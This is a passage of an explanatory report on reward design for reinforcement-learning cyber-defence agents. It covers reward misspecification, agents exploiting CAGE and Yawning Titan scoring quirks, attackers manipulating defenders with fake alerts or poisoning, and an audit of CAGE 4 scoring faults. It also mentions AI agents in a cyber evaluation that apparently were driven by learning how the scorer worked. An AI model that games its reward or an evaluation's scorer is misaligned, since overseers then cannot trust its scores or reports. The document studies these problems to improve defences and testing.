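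Restricting the agent's choices in this way is more promising than trying to write an unhackable reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that when the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and for almost any two different sets of weights, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Nearly every approximate reward is therefore hackable, but a trivial loss meets the definition just as a total shutdown does, so a designer still has to find out how far the true score can fall and whether training is likely to produce that fall.

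### Wrong weights, concepts and scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguished three mistakes, all of which occur in network defence:

- The reward may count the right things with the wrong weights. CAGE 2 deducts the same point for restoring an idle computer as for restoring a busy server.
- It may use the wrong concept, such as whether a machine has power when the company cares whether people can work.
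- It may have the wrong scope, like the standard CAGE 2 reward that led Mujtaba and colleagues' agent to ignore three critical servers.

Pan and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. More capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the intended one, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the cars' average speed. Larger agents learned to stop cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could drive fast.

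These experiments are old and had nothing to do with security, but they are a reason to be careful with results from cyber gyms. The agent that won CAGE 2 had only 20,938 adjustable parameters in total, according to CSET and the Turing Institute, compared with 159 million for the Dota 2 agent. A larger defending agent might find exploits that a small one missed. The agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face were far more capable, though they were undergoing a cyber evaluation and were not defenders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that August that they seemed driven mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

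### What defending agents have done in cyber gyms

The shutdown and the locked accounts are thought experiments. The best-documented exploit by defending agents is excessive restoring, which they do even to the server they are supposed to keep running. In the MiniCAGE tests by Bates and colleagues, agents trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward restored the operational server about 12 times per 100-step episode, while the attacker disrupted it 0.03 times. Agents penalized only for these disruptions restored it 17 times, and the attacker disrupted it about 5 times.

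If each rebuild interrupts the service, both groups of defenders interrupted it more often than the attacker did. Some of those rebuilds removed a real intruder. But the second reward has no penalty for a rebuild, even an unnecessary one, and the standard reward's penalty for a rebuild is a tenth of its penalty for a disruption by the attacker.

Agents can also exploit the timing of the simulator's count of compromised machines. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained on the bonus for a clean network earned the full reward by restoring each compromised machine before the count. Bates and colleagues point out that the agent's observation can miss these break-ins too, so the agent cannot reliably tell a step with a break-in from one without. An intruder who needed only part of a step to copy a database would leave both the score and the observation unchanged.

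There is less evidence of agents that do too little. One example, an agent that collects Yawning Titan's bonus for doing nothing while an intruder holds 15 machines, is hypothetical. The agents that averaged a perfect score of zero with 9.3 machines compromised were active but ineffective, restoring machines at 68 steps out of 100 and placing decoys at 32. Castro and colleagues' language-model defenders are a closer case, because their prompt apparently made them less likely to restore machines. Agents may also neglect one part of the network, as when they protect the main server while enterprise machines stay compromised.

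### Predictable attackers and fixed turns

Some agents exploit the simulation instead of the reward. The reward may be reasonable, but the agent earns it by relying on something that would not be true of a real network. For example, *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) reports that a defender trained against an attacker with a fixed policy learned the attack pattern and protected whatever the attacker was likely to attack next.

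CAGE 2 has just two scripted attackers, and the winning entry had a separate set of neural networks for each. New attack techniques are a problem for defenders built this way. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the attacker new actions, and the defender can adapt only after the method has learned how an attacker would use them.

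McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of changing the attacker in MiniCAGE. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Attacker in training | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on exploring attacker | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Exploring | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

Agents trained only against the direct attacker lost more than five times as much to the exploring attacker as to the direct one. McFadden and colleagues conclude that training against both attackers reduces this problem. Agents trained this way did do better than specialists, which trained against one attacker, when facing the attacker the specialist hadn't trained against. But they lost twice as much to the direct attacker as the agents that specialized in it. Against a mixture of the two attackers, they did 1.2 points better than those specialists,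 a difference well within the margin of error.

The order of play also matters. Agents trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first were much less sensitive to the order, scoring −15.8 in that order and −21.0 when they moved first. They also did better on a mixture of orders than agents trained on that mixture (−18.3 against −24.6). Training under the harder condition seems to have helped more than training on a mixture of orders, at least in this gym.

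Attackers and defenders don't take turns on a real network, but they do in CAGE 2, and it is unclear which side moved first in earlier results. McFadden and colleagues describe the defender moving first as the original order, while Bates and colleagues describe the attacker moving first as standard, although the two teams share some members.

Agents can also come to depend on artefacts, features of the simulator that a real network lacks. Hicks and colleagues warn about "magic" observations, such as a list of which machines are compromised, that no monitoring tool could reliably supply. Even realistic observations can be more reliable in the simulator than on a real network. In CAGE 2, monitoring detects 95% of the attacker's successful break-ins. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker has just broken into a machine, and no alert appears, that detection rate lowers the chance of an intrusion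 to about 0.6%. If a company's real tools detect only half of all break-ins, the chance is still about 5%. An agent that learned in the simulator to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly ten. Faults in the reward code can mislead an agent in the same way.

### Attackers who use the reward against the defender

In security, an attacker can deliberately look for flaws in the reward, while in most fields a flaw does harm only if the agent happens to find it during training. For example, if the agent takes a server offline after certain alerts, anyone who can trigger those alerts can take the server offline without breaking into it.

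In the earlier order system example, isolation costs 18,000 for a two-hour outage, a breach costs 600,000, and isolating pays when the probability of a breach is above 3%. If 5 in every 100 alerts come from a real intruder and the agent cannot tell which ones, it should isolate the system after every alert. An attacker who sends a fake alert whenever the system comes back can then keep it offline all day, which costs the company 216,000. Each fake alert may require only a malformed web request, like the ones that resembled the real intrusion in Du and Kiekintveld's network. An attacker can use up a downtime budget in the same way.

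The attacker can also exploit the obvious defence, which is to let the agent adjust its estimate. Adding 67 fake alerts to the 100 ordinary ones lowers the share of real ones to just under 3%. The agent should then ignore every alert, including the five real ones. The company's lowest possible loss rises from 1.8 million, the cost of 100 outages, to 3 million, the cost of five breaches. More fakes cannot raise it further, whereas they would keep adding to the loss if the agent never adjusted. But once the agent ignores alerts, the attacker can launch more real attacks.

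This is an automated version of an old tactic. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" adversary, who keeps setting off intrusion alarms so that administrators disable or ignore them before a different attack. It also describes an "attrition" adversary, who tries to keep a system down long enough to damage the organisation. An attacker can use fake alerts against a defending agent for either purpose.

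An attacker doesn't need to know the reward function to exploit the agent. Sending one fake alert and watching whether the server goes offline may be enough. A copy of the agent would make this easier because the attacker could experiment in private. CSET and the Turing Institute warn that attackers could probably steal and reverse-engineer agents that run on the machines they protect. Running the agent in a separate data centre makes theft harder but gives attackers more opportunities to interfere with its communications.

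The closest experimental evidence comes from alert inspection, where a learned policy tries to keep a security team's queue of alerts from growing too long. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) trained an attacker to generate the alerts that would harm this policy most. The policy held up surprisingly well at first. The researchers then looked for assumptions in the defender's model that an attacker could violate, and found an attack that overwhelmed the policy. Retraining on that attack made the policy robust to it, and the researchers found no other harmful attacks. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the first test had also found no serious weakness. The policy did not take servers offline, so the experiment does not show how much downtime an attacker could cause.

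*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers are more likely to influence what an agent observes through their behaviour than by altering its data directly. Encryption can help prevent tampering with logs and traffic, and an attacker with enough access to tamper with them would hardly need to deceive the agent. The paper's training framework includes attackers that deceive the agent during training (poisoning) and after it (evasion). If an agent keeps learning on a live network, an intruder could poison it by harmlessly triggering the same alert for weeks, until the agent learned to ignore it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) raises the question of whether an agent can still identify the best actions after such interference.

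Training against an attacker that learns partly addresses this problem. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) treats intrusion response as a game in which the attacker adapts to the defender, and computes strategies for both through repeated play. It notes that most earlier work trained defenders against static attackers, so little was known about how they would cope with adaptive ones. The attacker's reward matters as much as the defender's. If the simulated attacker earns points only for compromising machines, it gets no reward for using false alarms to shut down the order system, and the defender will never practise against that attack. The attacker should also earn points for every outage it provokes, including shutdowns by the defender.

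## How a reward function is tested

Researchers in autonomous cyber defence usually report an agent's average reward per episode. Hicks and colleagues point out that this measures how well the agent has maximised its reward function, so a high average cannot show that the function was right.

A test therefore needs measures that do not come from the reward. For data loss and uptime, they should include at least the data stolen, altered or destroyed, the user-minutes lost (forty people locked out for 25 minutes lose 1,000), the time from break-in to eviction, and the worst cases. These invented results compare two agents trained on the same reward:

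| Average per incident | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | −18 | −22 |
| Files stolen | 40 | 5 |
| User-minutes lost | 900 | 1,100 |
| Minutes to eviction | 6 | 9 |
| Files stolen, worst 5% of incidents | 700 | 60 |

Agent A has the higher return, interrupts users less and evicts intruders sooner. But in one incident out of twenty it loses hundreds of files, so many companies would prefer agent B. The Turing Institute's ground-truth score is also independent of the reward, but it covers only compromised machines.

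Designers should choose these measures before training and hold back some incidents for testing. If they keep adjusting the reward until one measure improves, that measure becomes another target and is no longer an independent check.

### Checks before training

Designers can find some faults without training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Four of the checks identify definite faults: unsafe shaping, a mismatch with people's judgment of which of two drives is better, the wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes that agents learn to use. The other four point to possible faults, such as a missing term or two terms that count the same outcome.

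The simplest check is to take two sequences of events that people can easily rank, add up the reward for each, and see whether the totals give the same ranking. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher total.

The same check works on CAGE 2's penalties. In one incident, an intruder controls a receptionist's computer, which holds nothing of value, for 50 steps before the agent restores it. In another, an intruder controls an enterprise server for three steps and copies the customer records before the agent restores the server. Counting only these machines, and without discounting, the agent loses:

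- $50 \times 0.1 + 1 = 6$ points for the receptionist's computer
- $3 \times 1 + 1 = 4$ points for the server.

Nearly any company would prefer the first incident, but the agent loses fewer points in the second. A penalty of more than 2 points for the theft would make the second incident score lower.

To check a reward function's tolerance for risk, the designer compares a safe option with a gamble. In CAGE 2, the penalty is 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 points for a disruption of the operational server. If leaving the machine alone leads either to no loss or to one disruption, the two options are equal when the chance of a disruption is 10%. The server's managers can say whether they would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing their most critical service to avoid rebuilding one machine. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine driving rewards required safer driving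 than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

To look for a loophole, the designer takes a recording of undesirable behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the total rewards of the two versions. Suppose an agent in Yawning Titan leaves a node isolated long after the intruder has gone. In the edited version, the agent reconnects the node at one step where it had done nothing. Under the listed reward terms, reconnecting earns 0 and doing nothing earns 0.5, so the edited version scores half a point less, which means the agent is slightly rewarded for leaving users cut off.

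Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the comparison to many pairs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that people and the reward rank in the same order, $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the numbers of pairs tied only under the reward and only in people's judgement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose managers rank four incidents from least to most serious:

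| Incident, from least to most serious | Points lost in CAGE 2 |
|---|---|
| Agent restores an idle server after a false alarm | 1 |
| Agent restores the busy file server after a false alarm | 1 |
| Intruder holds the receptionist's computer for 50 steps | 6 |
| Intruder copies the customer records in three steps | 4 |

Of the six pairs, four agree, one is reversed and one is tied only under the reward. The coefficient is $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or 0.55. It gives every pair the same weight, but reversing the last two incidents is much more serious than reversing the first two would be, so a designer should still look at each disagreement.

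Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a small test problem. Access to the coefficient raised their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies by 41%. The study was small and its test problem was far simpler than network defence, but the method needs only a list of incidents and someone to rank them.

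### Written reasons for each term

Specialists at a workshop held by Hicks and colleagues in November 2025 advised designers to justify the reward in terms of the defensive objective and document their reasons. For the restore penalty in CAGE 2, designers would have to explain the size of the penalty as well as the outage it represents.

Hicks and colleagues also warn about false equivalences, where a reward gives the same value to quite different events, such as restoring a user's computer and restoring an operational server. A designer can find such cases by listing all events with equal penalties and asking the people who run the network whether they would treat those events as equal.

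Their third recommendation is to avoid unneeded shaping and, where possible, reward only a few goals that the agent can reach. This advice draws on the Turing Institute's experiments with sparse rewards, and some of the same researchers worked on both, so it does not independently confirm those results.

### Faults in CAGE 2's reward code

A well-justified reward can still fail if the software calculates it incorrectly. In CAGE 2, only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. *CybORG++*, which describes a corrected version of CAGE 2, also reports that some decoys did not work as intended and that the defending agent's observations sometimes missed break-ins, which greatly reduced the detection rate on certain machines.

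A missing penalty changes which actions increase an agent's total reward. Suppose an intruder can enter an enterprise machine by two exploits, but only the first triggers the penalty of 1 point per step. Restoring the machine loses the agent 1 point. If the intruder would otherwise stay for 20 steps, a restore after the first exploit avoids 20 points in penalties, but a restore after the second avoids none on that machine. An agent that can tell the exploits apart may learn to ignore the second unless it leads to penalties elsewhere.

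If the agent cannot tell the penalised exploit from the unpenalised one and both are equally common, the expected penalty for an intrusion falls by half. The agent should then restore the machine only when the probability of an intrusion is above 10%, instead of 5%. Decoys could make this worse, because if a decoy makes the attacker more likely to use the unpenalised exploit, the agent has a reason to place it even when it doesn't stop the attack.

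This agent would score well in an evaluation that uses the same faulty code. The developers did not measure how much the faults had affected trained agents. They compared MiniCAGE, their faster reimplementation of CAGE 2, with the original, using six pairs of attackers and defenders with different strategies, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. This is useful evidence that the two simulators behave alike, but it does not show that either one penalises the right events.

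### The audit of CAGE 4

In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski of the Rochester Institute of Technology published a much more detailed audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They examined the simulator, the official evaluation script, two trained defenders and five published tables of results. The defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become standard baselines because their developers released the code and the trained networks.

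Rice and colleagues built a recorder that logs what each agent did and the reward at every step. In some runs it also logs which machines the attacker actually held. They tested each defender over 100 episodes of 500 steps, using the same 100 starting conditions for every defender so that they could compare results episode by episode. The attackers were the standard one and one they designed to focus on damaging services. To check their setup, they reproduced the published scores closely, getting −191.34 for KEEP (published as −193.68) and −131.34 for H-MARL (published as −129.53).

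The simulator deducts one point for every restore that a defender orders. A comment in the code describes this as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, but the challenge's published reward tables omit it. KEEP orders about 77 restores per episode, and the penalty makes up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL orders about 37, and the penalty makes up 27.3% of its loss. In the paired tests, H-MARL scored 50.89 points higher than KEEP, and the restore penalty accounts for 40.3 of those points. H-MARL may restore less because it defends better, so the penalty does not make its lead an error. But a reader of the published tables would wrongly attribute the whole gap to interrupted users and successful attacks.

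The penalty for ordering a restore also overlaps with other penalties. If a restore stops someone from working, the defenders lose a point for ordering it and more points for the failed work. Knox and colleagues' check for redundant terms would have flagged this overlap.

#### Charges for restores that never happened

A restore takes five steps in CAGE 4, and the simulator discards any further action the agent chooses during that time without an error message. It still deducts a point if the discarded action is a restore, so an agent that chooses to restore at five consecutive steps loses five points for one restore. The observation described in the challenge's documentation does not show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to track how long its own actions take.

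KEEP and H-MARL avoid these charges because their developers added code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched the checks off and tested the same trained defenders again:

| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Restores ordered from busy agents, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

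H-MARL carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes. The attacker gained nothing and no user lost extra work, but the defender's loss more than doubled. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that a CAGE 4 score can change even if the defence stays the same.

The check also matters during training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without it, in four pairs of runs. The agents trained without the check scored higher after 100 updates in every pair, but lower from 200 updates on. When both groups were tested with the check after 400 updates, those trained without it averaged −707.6 and those trained with it averaged −457.8. The charge probably explains only part of the difference, because the check also changes which steps the algorithm learns from and how it assigns rewards to earlier decisions.

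#### Chance and the choice of measure

The official evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the agent's random choices. For KEEP, those choices and their consequences account for about 89% of the variation between episodes. Two tests of the same trained policy, each averaged over the same 100 starting conditions, differed by as much as 14.9 points. Only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the official leaderboard, so their order may be due to chance if they vary as much as KEEP.

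Another common measure is the share of restores that were correct, which depends on how "correct" is defined. In the simulator's true state, 45.6% of KEEP's restores were on compromised machines. The figure is 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever an alert had flagged the machine since its last cleaning.

A high share of correct restores does not guarantee a good score either. Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that ordered restores of machines the simulator knew to be compromised. Judged by the simulator's true state, 65.2% of the combined system's restores were correct, but it scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. The rule sent about 402 orders per episode, but only about 74 ran. When the rule waited for agents to become idle, the system carried out exactly the same actions and scored within 6 points of KEEP, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

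### What the audit means for published comparisons

Rice and colleagues reviewed the official leaderboard and the results tables of four papers from 2026. None of these five sources gave all the information needed for a fair comparison, which includes the exact trained agent, the random seeds and spread of scores, what was scored on which scenario, and the attacker. One paper reported a score of −146.2 for its defenders but more than 227 restores per episode in separate trials. If every restore lowers the score by a point, the two figures cannot describe the same runs. Either the score left out this penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer restores.

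The language-model defenders that Castro and colleagues tested in CAGE 4 also had orders discarded by the simulator. Their prompt did not offer waiting as an action. In a sample of 499 decisions from one episode, the researchers found a group of 101 in which an agent typically noted that its decoy was still being set up and then ordered an analysis anyway, which the simulator discards. Some of the gap between these defenders and the trained ones may therefore reflect discarded orders rather than poor judgement, though only discarded restores directly lower the score.

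Large score differences in CAGE 4 are still informative. Doing nothing scored −6,593, compared with −187 for KEEP, a gap too large for any restore penalty to explain. Differences of 10 or 20 points between good defenders are much less informative unless the researchers also report how many restores were ordered and completed, and repeat the test with different random choices.

Rice and colleagues recommend that the simulator report an error when a busy agent receives an order and penalize only the restores it accepts. Correcting the fault would make new scores incomparable with old ones. The maintainers gave this reason in 2024 when they said they would probably leave a related fault in the restore penalty unchanged. A reasonable solution would be to release the corrected simulator under a new version number and retest both reference defenders on it. The audit covers only CAGE 4 and two learned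 defenders. CAGE 2 cannot have the same problem with busy agents because its actions finish in one step.

### A practical order for testing

Designers should start with short scenarios that they can score by hand. They write down the penalty each event should receive, run the scenario in the simulator with scripted actions, and compare the simulator's penalties with their own. Trying every exploit once would probably have revealed the missing penalties in CAGE 2, and ordering two restores in a row would have revealed the extra penalty in CAGE 4.

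Designers can then vary the weights, for instance by halving and doubling the penalty for a restore, and retrain the agent each time. If the numbers of files stolen and user-minutes lost barely change, the exact weight matters little. Each version needs several training runs, because with only one, a designer could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the reward. When Rice and colleagues continued training three copies of KEEP that differed only in their random seeds, the final scores ranged from −317 to −190.

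The next tests should vary the attacker and the order of play, because a reward function that produces good behaviour against only one attacker in one order has not passed. KEEP lost about six times as much to the attacker that focused on damaging services as to the standard attacker. The order of moves also had a large effect in McFadden and colleagues' tests of MiniCAGE.

Testing a reward function should also include looking at what the agent does. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a tool that plots an agent's actions in CAGE 2 and counts how often it uses each one. For any step, the tool shows the network as the agent perceives it beside the true state, a comparison that an average score does not provide. A designer could use it to see whether a pointless restore followed a misleading alert or happened when the agent had no sign of an intruder. The paper does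 not report a test of whether the tool helps people find faults.

The last step before deployment is testing on an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues advise checking that actions, observations and rewards in emulation match those in the simulator. A designer can measure how long a restore takes and how many user sessions it interrupts, then correct the penalties. Emulation is too slow for most training, but a few hundred well-chosen episodes could reveal a wrong assumption about outages.

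### Why a live network cannot be scored the same way

A simulator has a complete record of which machines the attacker controls. On a live network, the defender has only alerts and logs, so any score based on them leaves out an intruder who doesn't appear in them. A company can measure most outages and count restores, but it cannot simply recompute a penalty for compromised machines.

Rice and colleagues estimate the error from some of their CAGE 4 runs, in which a program kept a list of machines that alerts had flagged and nobody had cleaned since. Against the standard attacker, the list contained 38% of the defended machines on average, while only about 21% were compromised. In a network of 100 machines, a reward based on this list would penalise the agent for 38 intrusions, of which about 11 would be real, and would miss about 10 other real ones.

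An agent that kept learning from such a reward could exploit it. Restoring a machine takes it off the list whether or not an intruder was there, so the agent would gain from restoring clean machines after false alarms. It would also gain from any action that reduced the number of alerts, such as scanning less often.

A company can get better evidence by hiring testers to attack its network. The testers know which machines they control and which files they have copied, so the company can measure how long it took to evict them and how much data it lost in that attack. The company learns little from the test about real intruders who use other methods. Investigators may later work out what happened in a real breach, but often too late for the agent to learn which of its actions helped.

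In a simulator, a designer can replay an episode without the agent's decision to isolate a server and see whether the intruder steals anything. On a real network, even a perfect investigation could not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent isolates a server and no data are lost, the company may never know whether it prevented a theft or locked people out unnecessarily.
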